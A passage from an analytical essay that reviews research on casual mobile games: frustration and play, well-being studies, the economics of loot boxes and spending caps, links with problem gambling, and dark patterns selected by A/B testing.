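Players found hard games more frustrating than regular ones, but their urge to continue was about the same after both. The urge was weakest after easy games, about a quarter of a standard deviation lower than after regular games. The easy games were beginners' levels played by experienced people, who never lost them. This may explain the apparent conflict with Ascarza and colleagues' test, in which players given easier boards played more but still lost about half their rounds.

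Reported urges may also be a poor guide to what people do. After losing a level 100 stages too hard for them, the students said they wanted to play on, but the researchers did not measure whether they would have. In the Angry Birds data, more players quit at harder levels. Players may feel a strong urge to continue in the minute after a defeat and still give up the next day.

Students who reported more flow also reported a stronger urge to keep playing. Arousal accounted for 44% of the variation in urge after regular games, and flow for another 22%. This doesn't show that flow causes the urge, because the same people rated everything at the same moment, and someone who agrees that they "felt completely absorbed" will probably also agree that all they want is to keep playing. The flow scores also contain an error. Average flow in the regular games was 2.83, but the paper gives averages of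 3.16 for the top quarter of players and 0.49 for the bottom quarter. The middle half would then have to average about 3.8, which is higher than the top quarter's average.

Researchers disagree about whether flow is a benefit or a warning sign. *Flowing in the net of disordered gaming* describes a "paradox of flow" in which the same intense focus that can help people learn also makes them lose track of everything else. A studio that measured only flow couldn't tell whether that focus was good or bad for its players. After each game, Larche and Dixon also asked participants about positive feelings, but their paper does not report the results, so it can't show whether the frustrating games were less enjoyable.

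### Playing to escape boredom

*Winning isn't everything* (Larche and Dixon, 2021), a later experiment, compared the 20 participants who most often used games to escape bad moods or boredom with the 20 who did so least. The escape players experienced more flow and more positive feelings while playing Candy Crush. They also reported more arousal and a stronger urge to continue, but only after games that matched their skill.

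These players seem to have enjoyed the game more and wanted it more. They were also more prone to boredom in daily life, which was associated with symptoms of depression, so any harm would come from what the play displaced. In the University of Waterloo's *Smartphone gaming can be harmful for some seeking relief from boredom*, Dixon warns of a cycle in which playing lifts a low mood but takes time from healthier activities, which deepens the depression. This remains a hypothesis because the experiment measured people only once. The players may simply have found a pleasant way to cope with boredom they already had.

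Larche suggests letting players choose a time limit in the game. Researchers could also use the limit to compare how long people meant to play with how long they actually played. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment can't establish how common the cycle is, but it gives researchers a reason to look beyond the average player.

### What studios have said they measure

According to GamesBeat's *Zynga’s chief designer shares tips learned from social games*, the social games company Zynga tracked how many people a game reached, how many it retained and how much revenue it made, and wanted each new feature to improve one of these. In Kotaku's *Zynga Protests That Their Games Are Creative, And That Numbers Breed Fun*, the designer Brian Reynolds describes a test in FrontierVille. Zynga had noticed that new players who finished building a cabin were more likely to stay, so it started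 players with 15 horseshoes instead of 10. More of them finished the cabin and early retention rose, and Reynolds said that "in that way, essentially, it made the game more fun."

He may have been right, since the extra horseshoes helped people past a slow stretch. But Reynolds inferred the fun from a test that measured retention. He also described how crops in FarmVille, another Zynga game, withered if players stayed away, and how friends who visited the farm could see them. He called shame a very good motivator for getting people to come back. Shame can raise retention in this way without making a game more fun.

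Researchers have also inferred players' feelings from game records. The industry blog Liquid and Grit summarizes a study of almost 12 million Candy Crush Saga players between 2014 and 2016. The researchers counted players' attempts and levels, assumed that players became bored when they left, and called the engagement pattern they found "happy-get-happier". These counts don't show whether a player who left was bored or frustrated, or whether one who kept playing was happy or unable to stop.

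The phrase "fun pain" is weaker evidence of what studios did than Reynolds's statements are. Writers on free-to-play games often credit the phrase to Roger Dickey, a Zynga designer, and use it for an irritation that players will pay to remove. It fits the gates and limited lives of match-three games well, but it doesn't show what Zynga tested or whether anyone there measured the pain. Reynolds described particular changes and what the company looked at afterwards, though he gave no figures for their effects.

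None of these accounts describes a studio measuring whether players wanted to stop and couldn't. Some studios may have collected such data in playtests and surveys, which they rarely publish. Zynga may have done so, but its chief designer did not include this among the measures that new features had to serve.

### Play time and well-being

In *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being*, Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski (2021) surveyed players of two games and compared their answers with play records from Electronic Arts and Nintendo, which are far more accurate than players' own estimates. Those who had played more felt slightly better. If games commonly kept people playing when it was bad for them, heavier players might be expected to feel worse. The correlation could be because play lifts people's mood or because people in a good mood play more.

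Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues (2022), in *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being*, followed 38,935 players of seven games for six weeks. They examined whether people who played more than usual in one two-week period felt better or worse than usual in the next. Comparing people with themselves rules out explanations based on lasting differences between them, such as personality, but not those based on changes in their lives, such as losing a job.

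An extra hour of play a day predicted a rise of 0.03 points on a 13-point scale of positive and negative feelings (95% interval −0.09 to 0.16). It also predicted a drop of 0.04 points on an 11-point scale of life satisfaction (95% interval −0.15 to 0.09). The researchers estimate that an average player would have to play ten more hours a day to notice any difference in how they felt.

Players' reasons for playing seemed to matter more than how long they played. A one-point rise in intrinsic motivation predicted a later rise of 0.18 in life satisfaction. Extrinsic motivation, which the researchers connect with a sense of compulsion, predicted lower scores on both well-being scales. But the intervals around both of these estimates included zero, as they did for playing time, so the evidence that feeling compelled makes people worse off is suggestive at most.

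Ballou and colleagues studied 703 American adults who had together played over 140,000 hours on the Nintendo Switch. They found no clear relationship between well-being and time played over periods from an hour to a year, but could not rule out an effect large enough to matter. Players who thought gaming supported their work, social life and daily routines had higher well-being. However, the scale used to measure this perceived support was a draft, and people who feel low may be quicker to blame their games.

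These studies are good evidence against the belief that time spent gaming generally lowers well-being. They are weaker evidence about casual mobile games, because none of the seven games in the larger study is a mobile puzzle game. Just over half of Ballou and colleagues' sample had not played any Nintendo-published game in the two weeks before the survey, and the logs left out whatever participants played on their phones.

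The study may also have missed the people most at risk. At most 3% of the players Vuorre and colleagues invited took part, and those who dropped out were younger, less satisfied with life and more extrinsically motivated. The researchers removed sessions longer than ten hours as possible logging errors. Still, the full data might not have shown harm. When the researchers assumed that the dropouts had felt worse than predicted, the estimated effect of play became positive.

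A larger gap is that both studies looked at how much people played, regardless of why. An extra hour of play on a free weekend may be good for someone even if an extra hour spent keeping crops from withering is not. To find out, a studio would have to survey well-being in both groups of an A/B test that changed how much people played.

### How a few can be harmed when the average is zero

An average effect near zero can mean that nobody is affected, or that gains and losses cancel out. Suppose an extra hour of play a day raises the mood of 98% of players by 0.05 points and lowers the mood of the other 2% by 1 point. The average change is 0.98 × 0.05 − 0.02 × 1, or about 0.03, the same as Vuorre and colleagues' estimate. The average would be the same if every player gained 0.03. With only three surveys from each person, the researchers could not reliably estimate a separate effect for each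 player.

Robinson and Berridge report that under 4% of people who receive opioids from a doctor for pain develop problematic use. Most of the others get pain relief, so a survey of all patients could find that the average person was better off. A survey of players could likewise find an average benefit even if games harmed a minority, though the rate of harm may be quite different.

The average still limits how many players could be seriously harmed. The lower bound of Vuorre and colleagues' interval for feelings was −0.09, so at most about 9% of players could be losing a full point for each extra daily hour, unless other players were benefiting from playing more.

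*The relationship between psycho-environmental characteristics and wellbeing in non-spending players* builds on earlier interviews in which people who played games designed to drive spending described problems with money, emotions, work or study, sleep and relationships. Some of these problems came from the time the games took rather than the money, because players can often avoid paying by waiting or repeating dull tasks. Interviews can't show how many players have such problems, but they show that a player who never pays can still be worse off. That player would appear in the studio's records as well retained and highly engaged.

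## Loot boxes and what high spenders pay for

*What Makes Players Pay?* (Amano and Simonov, 2024) analysed a mobile puzzle game in which 1.5% of players provided 90% of the revenue, almost entirely by buying loot boxes. Some of them may have wanted prizes that would help them win, while others may have enjoyed opening the boxes or been unable to stop.

### How a loot box works

Players usually begin by exchanging money for a virtual currency. In *The hidden intricacy of loot box design*, Ballou, Gbadamosi and Zendle (2022) drew on 141 games to list 32 ways loot boxes differ. They suggest that virtual currencies can disguise how much a player is spending. If a game sells credits in bundles of 50 and prices its items in multiples of 20, a player who spends 40 credits from one bundle has ten left over, and may buy more credits to avoid wasting those ten.

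The player pays for a draw, and the software picks a prize at random. Games sort prizes into rarity classes, and in many games the rarest are also the most powerful. Some games show the odds before the purchase. Many sell draws in batches, often at a discount. A player who draws a duplicate may be able to convert it into something else.

Some games limit bad luck with a feature that designers call "pity". It may guarantee a rare prize after a fixed number of failed draws, or improve the odds after each failure. Other features make winning seem closer or more common than it is. A wheel may stop just past the rare item, or the game may announce other players' wins. Ballou and colleagues explain how each feature could affect spending, but there is little direct evidence for most of them.

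### What a 1% chance costs

In the puzzle game Amano and Simonov studied, 12 coins often cost $8.10 and 50 coins bought eleven boxes, so a box cost about $3.07. Suppose a player wants one particular character and has a hypothetical 1% chance of getting it from each box. The player would need an average of 1 ÷ 0.01, or 100, boxes, at an expected cost of about $307.

Many players would pay much more or much less than that, because:

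chance of still lacking the character after *n* boxes = 0.99ⁿ

If each box has a 1% chance of containing a particular character, about 37% of players would still lack it after opening 100 boxes. Half of all players would have the character within 69 boxes, for about $212, but one in 20 would still lack it after spending more than $900. Someone who has opened 100 boxes without success can expect to need another 100 on average, because past failures don't change the odds.

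If the game guarantees the character on the 100th box, the average falls to about 63 boxes, or $195, and nobody pays more than $307. The guarantee protects the unluckiest players, but it also gives those who might have stopped after 90 failures a good reason to continue, since the character is at most ten boxes away. Ballou and colleagues suggest that guarantees may raise spending for this reason.

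Collecting a full set has a similar pull. If a set has ten equally likely characters, a player needs about 29 boxes on average to complete it, including ten for the last character. The collection fills quickly at first, which can make the end look closer than it is.

### How concentrated spending is

The puzzle game ran in Japan from April 2015 to July 2019. Players connected gemstones of the same colour to attack an enemy, and worked through 173 stages in order. They could bring up to four characters to each stage, and better characters made their attacks stronger. Players earned some characters by playing and got others from loot boxes, which accounted for 96% of spending in the game.

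Amano and Simonov had records of every round, box and purchase for 2.5 million users. The median user reached only stage 4 and opened three boxes. Players earned 93% of all coins by playing, so most people could open boxes without paying. The 37,294 high spenders bought about 316 coins each on average, worth roughly $200 at the price above. One user bought almost 50,000 coins, which would cost about $30,000 even at the game's lowest usual price.

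Figures on the concentration of spending are hard to compare because researchers count different groups. Amano and Simonov's 1.5% is a share of everyone who played, including the many who never paid. Ballou and colleagues cite an estimate that the top 1% of *spenders* on Counter-Strike: Global Offensive in China supplied 26% of the game's revenue there. *Heavy spenders in digital games* (Meschik, Hammer and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,308 Austrian students aged 10 to 19, of whom 818 had paid for something in a game during the past year. The top 10% of those who paid accounted for 61.4% of the spending. Students' spending was not significantly related to their family's affluence.

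### How random prizes separate two kinds of value

Amano and Simonov distinguish the functional value of a loot box, which is the help its contents give in winning, from its direct utility, which is whatever else makes a player want to open it. In a simplified version of their model:

value of playing = *a* + *b* × probability of winning

value of opening a box = *d* − cost of the box

A box's functional value is *b* multiplied by how much the box raises the probability of winning. Its direct utility is *d*, which would be zero for someone who cared only about winning.

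Players may value loot boxes for the characters they contain or for the enjoyment of opening them. Both kinds of value lead to the same purchase, so purchase counts can't separate them. Comparing players who have strong characters with players who have weak ones doesn't work either, because people who like opening boxes will have collected better characters.

The random prizes solve this problem. Two similar players at the same stage, with equally good characters, may each open a box and, by luck, one draws a rare character and the other a common one. If players open boxes to win, the lucky one now has less need of another box and more reason to go back to the game. If they open boxes just to open them, the prize should make little difference to what they do next.

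The table shows how much the chance of opening another box fell when the prize was one step rarer, in percentage points:

| Characters the player already had | Ordinary players | High spenders |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| Stronger | 2.6 | 0.03 |

High spenders with strong characters opened another loot box about 83% of the time, almost regardless of what they had just drawn. Among ordinary players, those who played the most reacted to their draws much like the rest, so heavy play doesn't explain why high spenders differed.

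The timing of purchases also suggests that players valued loot boxes for more than their usefulness. Early in the game, one or two boxes raised a player's win rate by a percentage point. In the late stages, the same gain took 50 to 60 boxes, or more than $150 if the player paid for them. Yet players opened boxes at about the same rate throughout.

To put a number on each kind of value, Amano and Simonov built a fuller model in which a player repeatedly chooses to play, open one box, open eleven or leave for good, while taking future rounds into account. They fitted it to the two groups separately and then calculated:

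functional share = (value with boxes − value if boxes could not improve the player's characters) ÷ (value with boxes − value without boxes)

| Point in the game | Functional share, ordinary players | Functional share, high spenders |
|---|---|---|
| All stages | 89.5% | 3.0% |
| Stage 5 | 93.7% | 21.9% |
| Stage 50 | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Final stage | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Much of the gap between the two groups' overall figures comes from how far players had progressed in the game, rather than what kind of people they were. Most ordinary players were in the early stages, where almost any new character helps. By stage 50, usefulness explained less than 7% of a box's value for ordinary players, and the difference from high spenders was well within the margin of error. The overall figure for ordinary players also depends on the model. When Amano and Simonov allowed tastes to vary within each group, it fell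 to 66%, while the figure for high spenders rose to 7.3%.

The groups differ more clearly in how much value they got. By the model's estimates, high spenders got about 90 times as much value from loot boxes as ordinary players did, but only 2.7 times as much from playing. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers formed the groups, since anyone who keeps buying loot boxes no matter what they draw will end up a high spender. The study describes these players' behaviour but can't show whether the game changed their tastes.

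### What direct utility might contain

Direct utility is what remains after the model has accounted for usefulness. It could be the thrill of the draw, the pleasure of completing a collection of over 2,000 characters, habit or a loss of self-control. It could also be usefulness that the model missed.

The 3% figure may be too low, because the model measures usefulness only in the 173 main stages, and 56% of all rounds took place in special events. These were harder, with the average player winning 74% of event rounds and 94% of main-stage rounds. If someone bought boxes to get a character for an event, the model would count the character's usefulness there as direct utility. Amano and Simonov found that players who took part more in events had a stronger taste for loot boxes. They attribute this to greater investment in the game, but the same pattern would be expected if boxes were useful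 in events. The model also leaves out the characters' colours, although these affect which gems a character can remove.

About a third of high spenders' direct utility came from their tendency to open one box right after another. When the researchers removed this tendency in a simulation, revenue fell by 91%. Long runs of purchases are not necessarily a sign of compulsion, because a player who saves up and then opens 20 boxes in one sitting would produce the same pattern.

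Economists often infer value from choices, assuming that someone who pays $3 for a box values it at $3 or more. This assumption fails if some players want the boxes without liking them. Amano and Simonov acknowledge that their data can't distinguish enjoyment of suspense from addiction or poor self-control, and warn against treating their estimates as measures of welfare.

Ibnat (2024), an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, raised the same problem in a discussion of the paper. She asked whether the high spenders' purchases show a market failure, in which people harm themselves in ways they don't take into account, or whether some of the spending reflects preferences that regulators should respect.

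Drummond, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Loot box spending is associated with greater distress*, cite research in which people who spent more on loot boxes reported more regret about their purchases. This suggests not all of the direct utility is lasting enjoyment, though people who spend more also have more to regret. The evidence for poor self-control is mixed, and *Exploring the relationships between psychological variables and loot box engagement, part 2* describes earlier findings on impulsivity as equivocal.

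### Hidden odds and selected wins

People may also pay too much because they overestimate their chances. To test this, Cordes, Dertwinkel-Kalt and Werner (2024), in *What Drives Demand for Loot Boxes?*, asked 617 people in the United Kingdom how much they would pay for simple lotteries with cash-backed coins as prizes, without the game, animations or characters.

Each lottery had a 1% chance of a large prize of 100 to 180 coins, a larger chance of 10 coins, and otherwise paid nothing. One group saw the full odds. Another saw only the total chance of winning something, much as a game might state the odds for a whole class of prizes. A third group saw the full odds and the five best results from 400 draws, as when a game announces only the rare wins. The researchers told this group how they had selected the results. The last group saw only the total chance and the five best results.

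Participants also estimated how many times they would win the large prize in 100 draws, for which the correct answer was one. The table compares each group with the one that saw only the full odds:

| What participants saw | Average offer | Estimated large wins per 100 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Total chance only | +45% | +12.3 |
| Full odds and best results | +43% | +3.1 |
| Total chance and best results | +100% | +17.4 |

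People who saw only the total chance tended to treat the two prizes as equally likely. For example, if a lottery had a 40% chance of paying something, they put the chance of the large prize near 20%. When Cordes and colleagues adjusted for these estimates, none of the increases in offers remained statistically significant. They conclude that inflated beliefs caused the overspending.

That explanation works well where the odds were hidden but is weaker for the group that saw the full odds and the best results. In that group, about two-thirds of the increase remained after the adjustment, although this figure was imprecise. In a follow-up with 414 people, the researchers gave some participants unbiased information about the odds and told them that the two prizes were not equally likely. These participants' estimates fell, but their offers hardly changed.

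Cordes and colleagues treat the offers from people who saw the full odds as the lotteries' true value, but these offers averaged roughly 10 coins for lotteries that paid an average of 4.3. Even these participants either enjoyed gambling or misjudged what they were buying. The experiment therefore shows that hiding the odds and showing selected wins increases what people will pay, but it doesn't show how much they would pay if they made no mistakes.

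Players in the Japanese puzzle game saw the odds before buying, so hidden odds can't explain their spending. They could still have misunderstood the odds or expected to be lucky, and the model would also have counted that as direct utility. In their experiment, Cordes and colleagues found no significant link between overspending and participants' answers to a self-control questionnaire.

### Simulating harder levels

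Amano and Simonov used their model to predict what would happen if the company changed the win rate on every stage:

| Change in win rate | Revenue | Rounds per ordinary player | Rounds per high spender |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50% | about 23 times as high | −81% | +47% |
| −10% | +123% | −20% | +4% |
| +10% | −27% | +6% | −3% |
| +50% | −46% | +7% | −6% |

When stages get harder, high spenders buy more boxes and keep going, while ordinary players leave. The direction of this effect is more believable than its size. The prediction for the hardest version is unrealistic because it would require high spenders to pay about 25 times as much as they do now. The model doesn't include income or budgets, which would limit their spending.

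Amano and Simonov suggest that the company chose not to make the game harder because it also needed ordinary players. A large audience moves a game up the app store charts and spreads it by word of mouth, which brings in new high spenders. This is plausible, but the simulation doesn't include these effects, so it can't show that the company had found the best balance.

Easier boards raised spending in Ascarza and colleagues' experiment, but the company made boards easier only for players who were losing interest, and it charged players to pass gates. In the Japanese game, people paid mainly for characters that helped them through difficult stages. Whether an easier game earns more therefore depends on what the studio sells and which players get the easier game.

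The simulation also shows that a studio tuning this game only for short-term revenue would make it harder, while one tuning it for retention would make it slightly easier. Neither metric measures whether high spenders enjoy the game.

Changing how widely the prizes varied in rarity had less effect. Halving the variation raised revenue by 30%, because boxes became less useful and high spenders opened more of them to get through the game. The model keeps direct utility the same however much the prizes vary, so we can't infer from this result how much the thrill of a rare prize matters.

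### Simulating bans and spending caps

In the simulation, a ban on all loot boxes cut the value ordinary players got from playing by 25.4% and left it almost unchanged for high spenders. The loss for ordinary players is probably close to a worst case, because Amano and Simonov removed the boxes without changing anything else. A real studio could make the stages easier or hand out characters in another way.

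The simulated ban also removed boxes that players opened with coins they had earned. When the researchers banned only paid openings, the average value from playing fell by just 2.1%. High spenders lost half the value they got from opening boxes, and the company lost all its loot box revenue. The main objection to banning paid boxes is therefore that the company would lose this source of funding for the game, rather than that ordinary players would suffer.

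Spending caps did better on both counts. Amano and Simonov simulated limits on what each player could spend over their whole time in the game:

| Lifetime cap | Value high spenders kept from opening boxes | Revenue the company kept |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 84% | 24.3% |
| $300 | 98.3% | 62.2% |
| $500 | 99.9% | 86.5% |

No ordinary player in the simulation spent as much as $100, so the caps did not reduce what they got from the boxes. High spenders lost little because value here means value minus price, and beyond $500 they were paying about as much as the boxes were worth to them.

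This makes the case for caps less dependent on what direct utility represents. If high spenders enjoy opening boxes, a $500 cap leaves them barely worse off on balance, and if they can't stop, it may help them. However, the main model gives all high spenders the same tastes, and it may be badly wrong about someone who spends $30,000. As Ibnat points out, the simulated players also don't foresee the cap. Real players might save their purchases for the hardest stages, and a real company might raise its prices.

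### The link with problem gambling

Problem gambling is gambling that harms a person's finances, work or relationships. Garea, Drummond and colleagues combined 15 studies of 16,229 people in *Meta-Analysis of the Relationship between Problem Gambling, Excessive Gaming and Loot Box Purchasing* and found a correlation of 0.26 between problem gambling symptoms and loot box spending (95% interval 0.15 to 0.38). *Loot boxes, problem gambling and problem video gaming* (2021), another review, found a correlation of 0.27, with a positive relationship in 12 of 13 publications.

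A correlation of 0.26 means that each measure accounts for about 7% of the variation in the other. The link has appeared repeatedly, though its strength varied widely between the studies, and it is far too weak to identify problem gamblers by their loot box purchases. All the studies questioned people only once, so they cannot show whether loot boxes lead people to gamble, gamblers are drawn to loot boxes, or a taste for risk leads to both. Garea and colleagues argue that any of these would be a concern, because even if loot boxes create no new gambling problems, companies would be earning a disproportionate amount from vulnerable people.

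*A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes* (Palmer, Brooks and Clark, 2025) describes two earlier studies that followed people over time, which can show whether loot box use or gambling came first. In an international sample of young adults, non-gamblers who spent more on loot boxes were more likely to have started gambling six months later. Spending on items with known contents did not predict this, which suggests that the link comes from the randomness of loot boxes rather than from spending in general. The other study, of Spanish adolescents, also found that loot box use predicted online gambling and gambling problems six months later.

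Palmer and colleagues repeated the study with young adults in British Columbia, but they had only 83 non-gamblers at the start and 54 at the follow-up. Loot box spending predicted how much these people later spent on gambling. It also predicted whether they started gambling, but in an analysis that used the earlier study's results as its starting point, so that finding is only partly independent of the earlier study. Across the whole sample, people who dropped out had spent more on loot boxes than those who stayed. Of the 83 people counted as non-gamblers, 35 had gambled before, so some may have been returning to gambling. None of these studies can rule out that a lasting trait leads people to buy loot boxes first and gamble later.

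Researchers also can't tell much about harm from the amount someone spends unless they know what that person can afford. Drummond and colleagues reanalysed two surveys by dividing each person's loot box spending by their disposable income. In the international survey, people who spent a higher share tended to report more psychological distress. Those who spent all their disposable income on loot boxes had about twice the risk of extreme distress of those who spent none, but the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for problem gambling. In the Chinese survey, they found no relationship between share spent and distress. About 1.4% of participants in the international survey spent at least half their disposable income on loot boxes, and about 0.3% spent all of it or more.

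Drummond and colleagues also cite evidence that when a company removed loot boxes from a game, spending fell specifically among the players at greatest risk of gambling harm. This suggests that loot boxes had attracted some of those players' money, and that the players wouldn't simply have spent as heavily on anything else in the game. It doesn't show whether they were better off, since they could have spent the money on another game or a bet.

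### The industry's reply and the Dutch ruling

Game companies reply that loot boxes are part of the game. Amano and Simonov quote the Entertainment Software Association, the US trade body, which calls them a voluntary feature and "another way to obtain virtual items". The industry has also compared them to Kinder Surprise, the chocolate eggs with a toy inside. On this view, a player always receives something, and high spenders are simply the people most absorbed in the game.

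Amano and Simonov's results support this reply for ordinary players early in the game, who opened boxes mostly because the characters helped them. The comparison with chocolate eggs is weaker. Garea and colleagues cite evidence that more than 90% of people who sell loot box items on online marketplaces get back less than the box cost. They add that spending on collectable card games, which also sell random contents, has not been linked to problem gambling.

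In 2022, the Dutch Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted an argument like the industry's. It overturned a lower court's ruling that the player packs in FIFA 22 were gambling. The Council held that opening packs was "not an isolated game", because people obtained and used the vast majority of packs as part of playing FIFA, which is a game of skill. The packs therefore needed no gambling licence. Austrian courts have reached the opposite conclusion about loot boxes in three cases, according to Meschik and colleagues.

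The Dutch court's reasoning depends on how most packs are used, but that may not be the use that brings in most of the money. In the Japanese puzzle game, high spenders accounted for only about a fifth of box openings (counting a pack of eleven as one opening) but 90% of revenue. FIFA 22 is very different because people compete against each other, so these figures can't show that the court was wrong about its packs. But loot boxes can be a useful part of the game for most people who open them and still earn most of their money from people who want them for other reasons.

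## Dark patterns and how metric-driven testing selects them

A dark pattern is a design that leads users to act against their own interests or intentions. Harry Brignull, a cognitive scientist, coined the term in 2010 for tricks in websites and apps, such as making people buy or sign up for something they didn't mean to. In games, critics apply it to loot boxes, timers, virtual currencies and requests to friends. Some studios choose these designs deliberately, while others may arrive at them by running many short tests and keeping whatever brings players back.

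### Time, money and friends

*Dark Patterns in the Design of Games* (Zagal, Björk and Lewis, 2013) defines a dark pattern as one that a game's creator uses on purpose to give players a negative experience, against their best interests and probably without their consent. This is the most influential definition among game researchers. An unpleasant experience alone doesn't make a pattern dark, because some people knowingly choose games that frighten them or even give them electric shocks. Deception alone doesn't either, because some racing games secretly speed up the cars behind a leading player to keep the race exciting. By this standard, secretly changing a match-three board is dark only if it works against the player.

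Zagal and colleagues sort dark patterns by what players lose, which can be time, money, or their standing and relationships with other people.

Zagal and colleagues' main example of a dark pattern involving time is FarmVille's withering crops. Suppose a crop ripens 12 hours after planting and withers 12 hours after that (these times are invented). Someone who plants at 8 p.m. on Monday must come back between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. on Tuesday or lose the crop. If they harvest and replant at noon, the next appointment falls between midnight and noon on Wednesday. Without the withering, they could return on Friday and still harvest the crop. Zagal and colleagues don't object to the wait, or to appointments that players can safely miss. In some Pokémon games, for example, certain creatures appear only at night, but a player can finish the game without catching them.

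Among patterns involving money, they discuss payments to skip an obstacle, which include the fee at a match-three gate. They do not list virtual currencies, but they suggest asking whether players are likely to lose track of their spending. Later classifications include virtual currencies for that reason. *Dark Patterns and Video Games* (Pons-Lopez, Jiménez-Torras and colleagues, 2026) lists Fortnite's currency, V-Bucks, at €8.99 for 1,000, €22.99 for 2,800 and €36.99 for 5,000, so one V-Buck costs between 0.74 and 0.90 cents, depending on the bundle.

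Suppose an item costs 1,200 V-Bucks. At the smallest bundle's rate that is €10.79, but a player with an empty account can't pay exactly that. The cheapest way to get the item is to buy two small bundles for €17.98, which leaves 800 V-Bucks, too few for a second item at the same price. If the player keeps buying small bundles and 1,200-V-Buck items, the balance returns to zero only after six bundles and five items, at a total cost of €53.94.

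The social example also comes from FarmVille, where players needed others as "neighbors" to make progress in some parts of the game. Zagal and colleagues quote a player who found it almost impossible to advance with fewer than eight neighbors without paying. A friend had recruited the player's mother, who then recruited the player and the player's father, two aunts and fiancée. Counting the friend, the player had six neighbors and still needed two. If nine people all become one another's neighbors, each has exactly eight and they can stop recruiting. But if one of them then quits, the other eight are each a neighbor short, so a player who is tired of the game may stay for their sake.

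### One daily reward, two players

Many games give a prize to anyone who logs in each day. Frommel and Mandryk (2022), in *Daily Quests or Daily Pests?*, found that players saw such rewards as beneficial, as negative, or as an obligation or chore. A player who opens the game every morning anyway gets free coins, while one who would rather skip a day may log in only to avoid missing the prize. The design is the same for both players, so you can't tell from the software alone whether it is a dark pattern.

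Zagal and colleagues accept that players differ. They suggest that a pattern is dark when most players must deal with it and it doesn't suit how they want to play. Applying this definition would require finding out what most players want, and their paper includes no survey.

Intent is even harder to establish. Zagal and colleagues say that dark patterns "do not happen by mistake", but outsiders rarely know why a studio added a feature, and its designers may sincerely see a daily reward as a gift. Public statements help only occasionally. Zynga's chief designer called shame a very good motivator for returning to a withered farm. His remark shows that he understood the pressure on players, but not that he wanted them to have a bad time.

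Deterding, Stenros and Montola (2020), in *Against "Dark Game Design Patterns"*, call the 2013 paper's definition incoherent. The definition depends on what designers intend and players experience, yet the paper labels particular features as dark in themselves. They also see a bias against the free casual and social games then on the rise, and argue that the labels ultimately rest on the researchers' own preferences. They would instead start from what communities of players and developers consider questionable. But they value the paper's questions about transparency and regret.

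Some later definitions don't depend on intent. *The Prevalence and Co-occurrences of Dark Patterns* (Chen, Wang and Xiao, 2026) quotes a 2022 European Union regulation that covers practices that materially distort or impair people's ability to make free and informed choices, "either on purpose or in effect". A thesis by Gordon Petrovskaya sorts the in-game purchases that players reported as problematic into 35 types, and counts a purchase as problematic if it could affect players negatively in any way.

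Defining dark patterns by their effects requires evidence of what a design does to people, which a test of return visits doesn't provide. Defining them by what players report misses anything players don't notice, such as a currency that hides how much they have spent.

### How common these designs are

Chen, Wang and Xiao examined the 50 free-to-play games that topped Google Play's US revenue chart on June 16, 2025. One of them played and recorded each game for about an hour, and another coded the recordings against a published list of dark patterns. They found four types in over 80% of the games: psychological manipulation, virtual currencies, purchases that get used up, and waits or appointments. The average game had more than six instances of psychological manipulation, a broad category that includes false urgency, random rewards and incomplete collections.

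These preliminary results depend heavily on the list. It counts any item that a player buys and uses up, so a match-three game that sells boosters qualifies even if it prices them openly. But an hour of play would not reach a gate that appears after level 40. The study also can't show whether dark patterns made these games successful, because it covered only the highest earners and didn't compare them with games that earned less.

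A much larger sample comes from a website where volunteers report dark patterns in mobile games. *Level Up or Game Over* (Niknejad, Mildner and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 1,496 games there that had at least one rating, out of more than 52,000 listed. Only 161, or 10.8%, had no reported pattern. Even the games the site classed as "healthy" averaged almost 16 reports each. But people who visit such a site are probably looking for dark patterns, and a popular game can collect more reports because more people rate it.

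Surveys of players give similarly high figures. CPRC's *Playing the Player* (2025), a report by Australia's Consumer Policy Research Centre with Monash University, found that 95% of players had encountered at least one dark pattern in the past year and 58% had encountered more than ten types. Gaming had caused some financial harm to 46% and had some negative effect on the well-being of 59%. The sample was 800 people who played at least weekly, according to ACS's *Exploitative video games harming Aussies study finds*. The last two percentages include anyone who reported any harm, which could range from a small regretted purchase to serious debt.

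Pons-Lopez and colleagues surveyed 927 Spanish players aged 16 to 25 in June 2025. One question was whether players had changed their daily routine to enter a game at a particular time. Most ratings were above the midpoint of a five-point scale, and the highest was for paying for a competitive advantage. Fortnite players rated this close to 4, although Fortnite's cosmetic items give no such advantage. The questions were about games in general, so the answers don't measure how players feel about the game they play most.

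Veiga, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns in Games*, asked 30 players to rate the harm of 13 patterns from 1 to 10 and found significant differences between patterns. They recruited this small sample partly through gaming forums. They also describe an earlier survey about Candy Crush Saga, in which time-limited boosters and levels that were too hard without a purchase made the game less enjoyable. That survey comes closer to measuring whether players get what a casual game should give them, because it asked about enjoyment rather than whether a pattern was present.

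*A Simulation Study on the Impact of Dark Patterns in Mobile Games* (Felbauer, 2024) suggests treating players' reports with some caution. Felbauer built a puzzle game and gave people different versions of it for 30 days. One had no dark patterns, and another had daily rewards, notifications, a wheel of random prizes and a fake high-score table on which a rival always retook the lead. In the final survey, 10 of 22 people with the second version felt that dark patterns had influenced them, but so did 6 of 19 people with the version that had none.

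Each of the two versions had 42 players who stayed beyond the first day. The group with dark patterns opened the app 6,835 times, 54% more than the other group's 4,424. Four players in the dark-pattern group finished all 501 levels, together accounting for at least half of the levels the group passed, so the difference in app openings may depend on a few enthusiasts. Felbauer concludes that the patterns reduced long-term satisfaction and trust, but a 30-day study is too short to establish that.

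### How short tests select these designs

A studio choosing between Felbauer's two versions by how often people opened the app would have kept the one with dark patterns, even without recognizing them as such. Aagaard, Doherty and colleagues (2022) studied how players and game creators see these designs. According to Veiga and colleagues' summary, the study found that dark patterns often come from industry pressures rather than malice.

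Repeated testing is one way a game could accumulate dark patterns. As a made-up example, suppose a team tests 100 changes to see whether they increase return visits. Half are meant to make the game more fun, and half pressure players to return. A penalty for staying away acts directly on return visits, while a better level increases them only if players notice and care. If 10% of the changes meant to add fun pass the test and 40% of those that add pressure do, the studio adopts five of the former and 20 of the latter. Four-fifths of the adopted changes would add pressure, even though the team proposed equal numbers of both kinds. The result would be different if fun raised return visits more reliably than pressure did.

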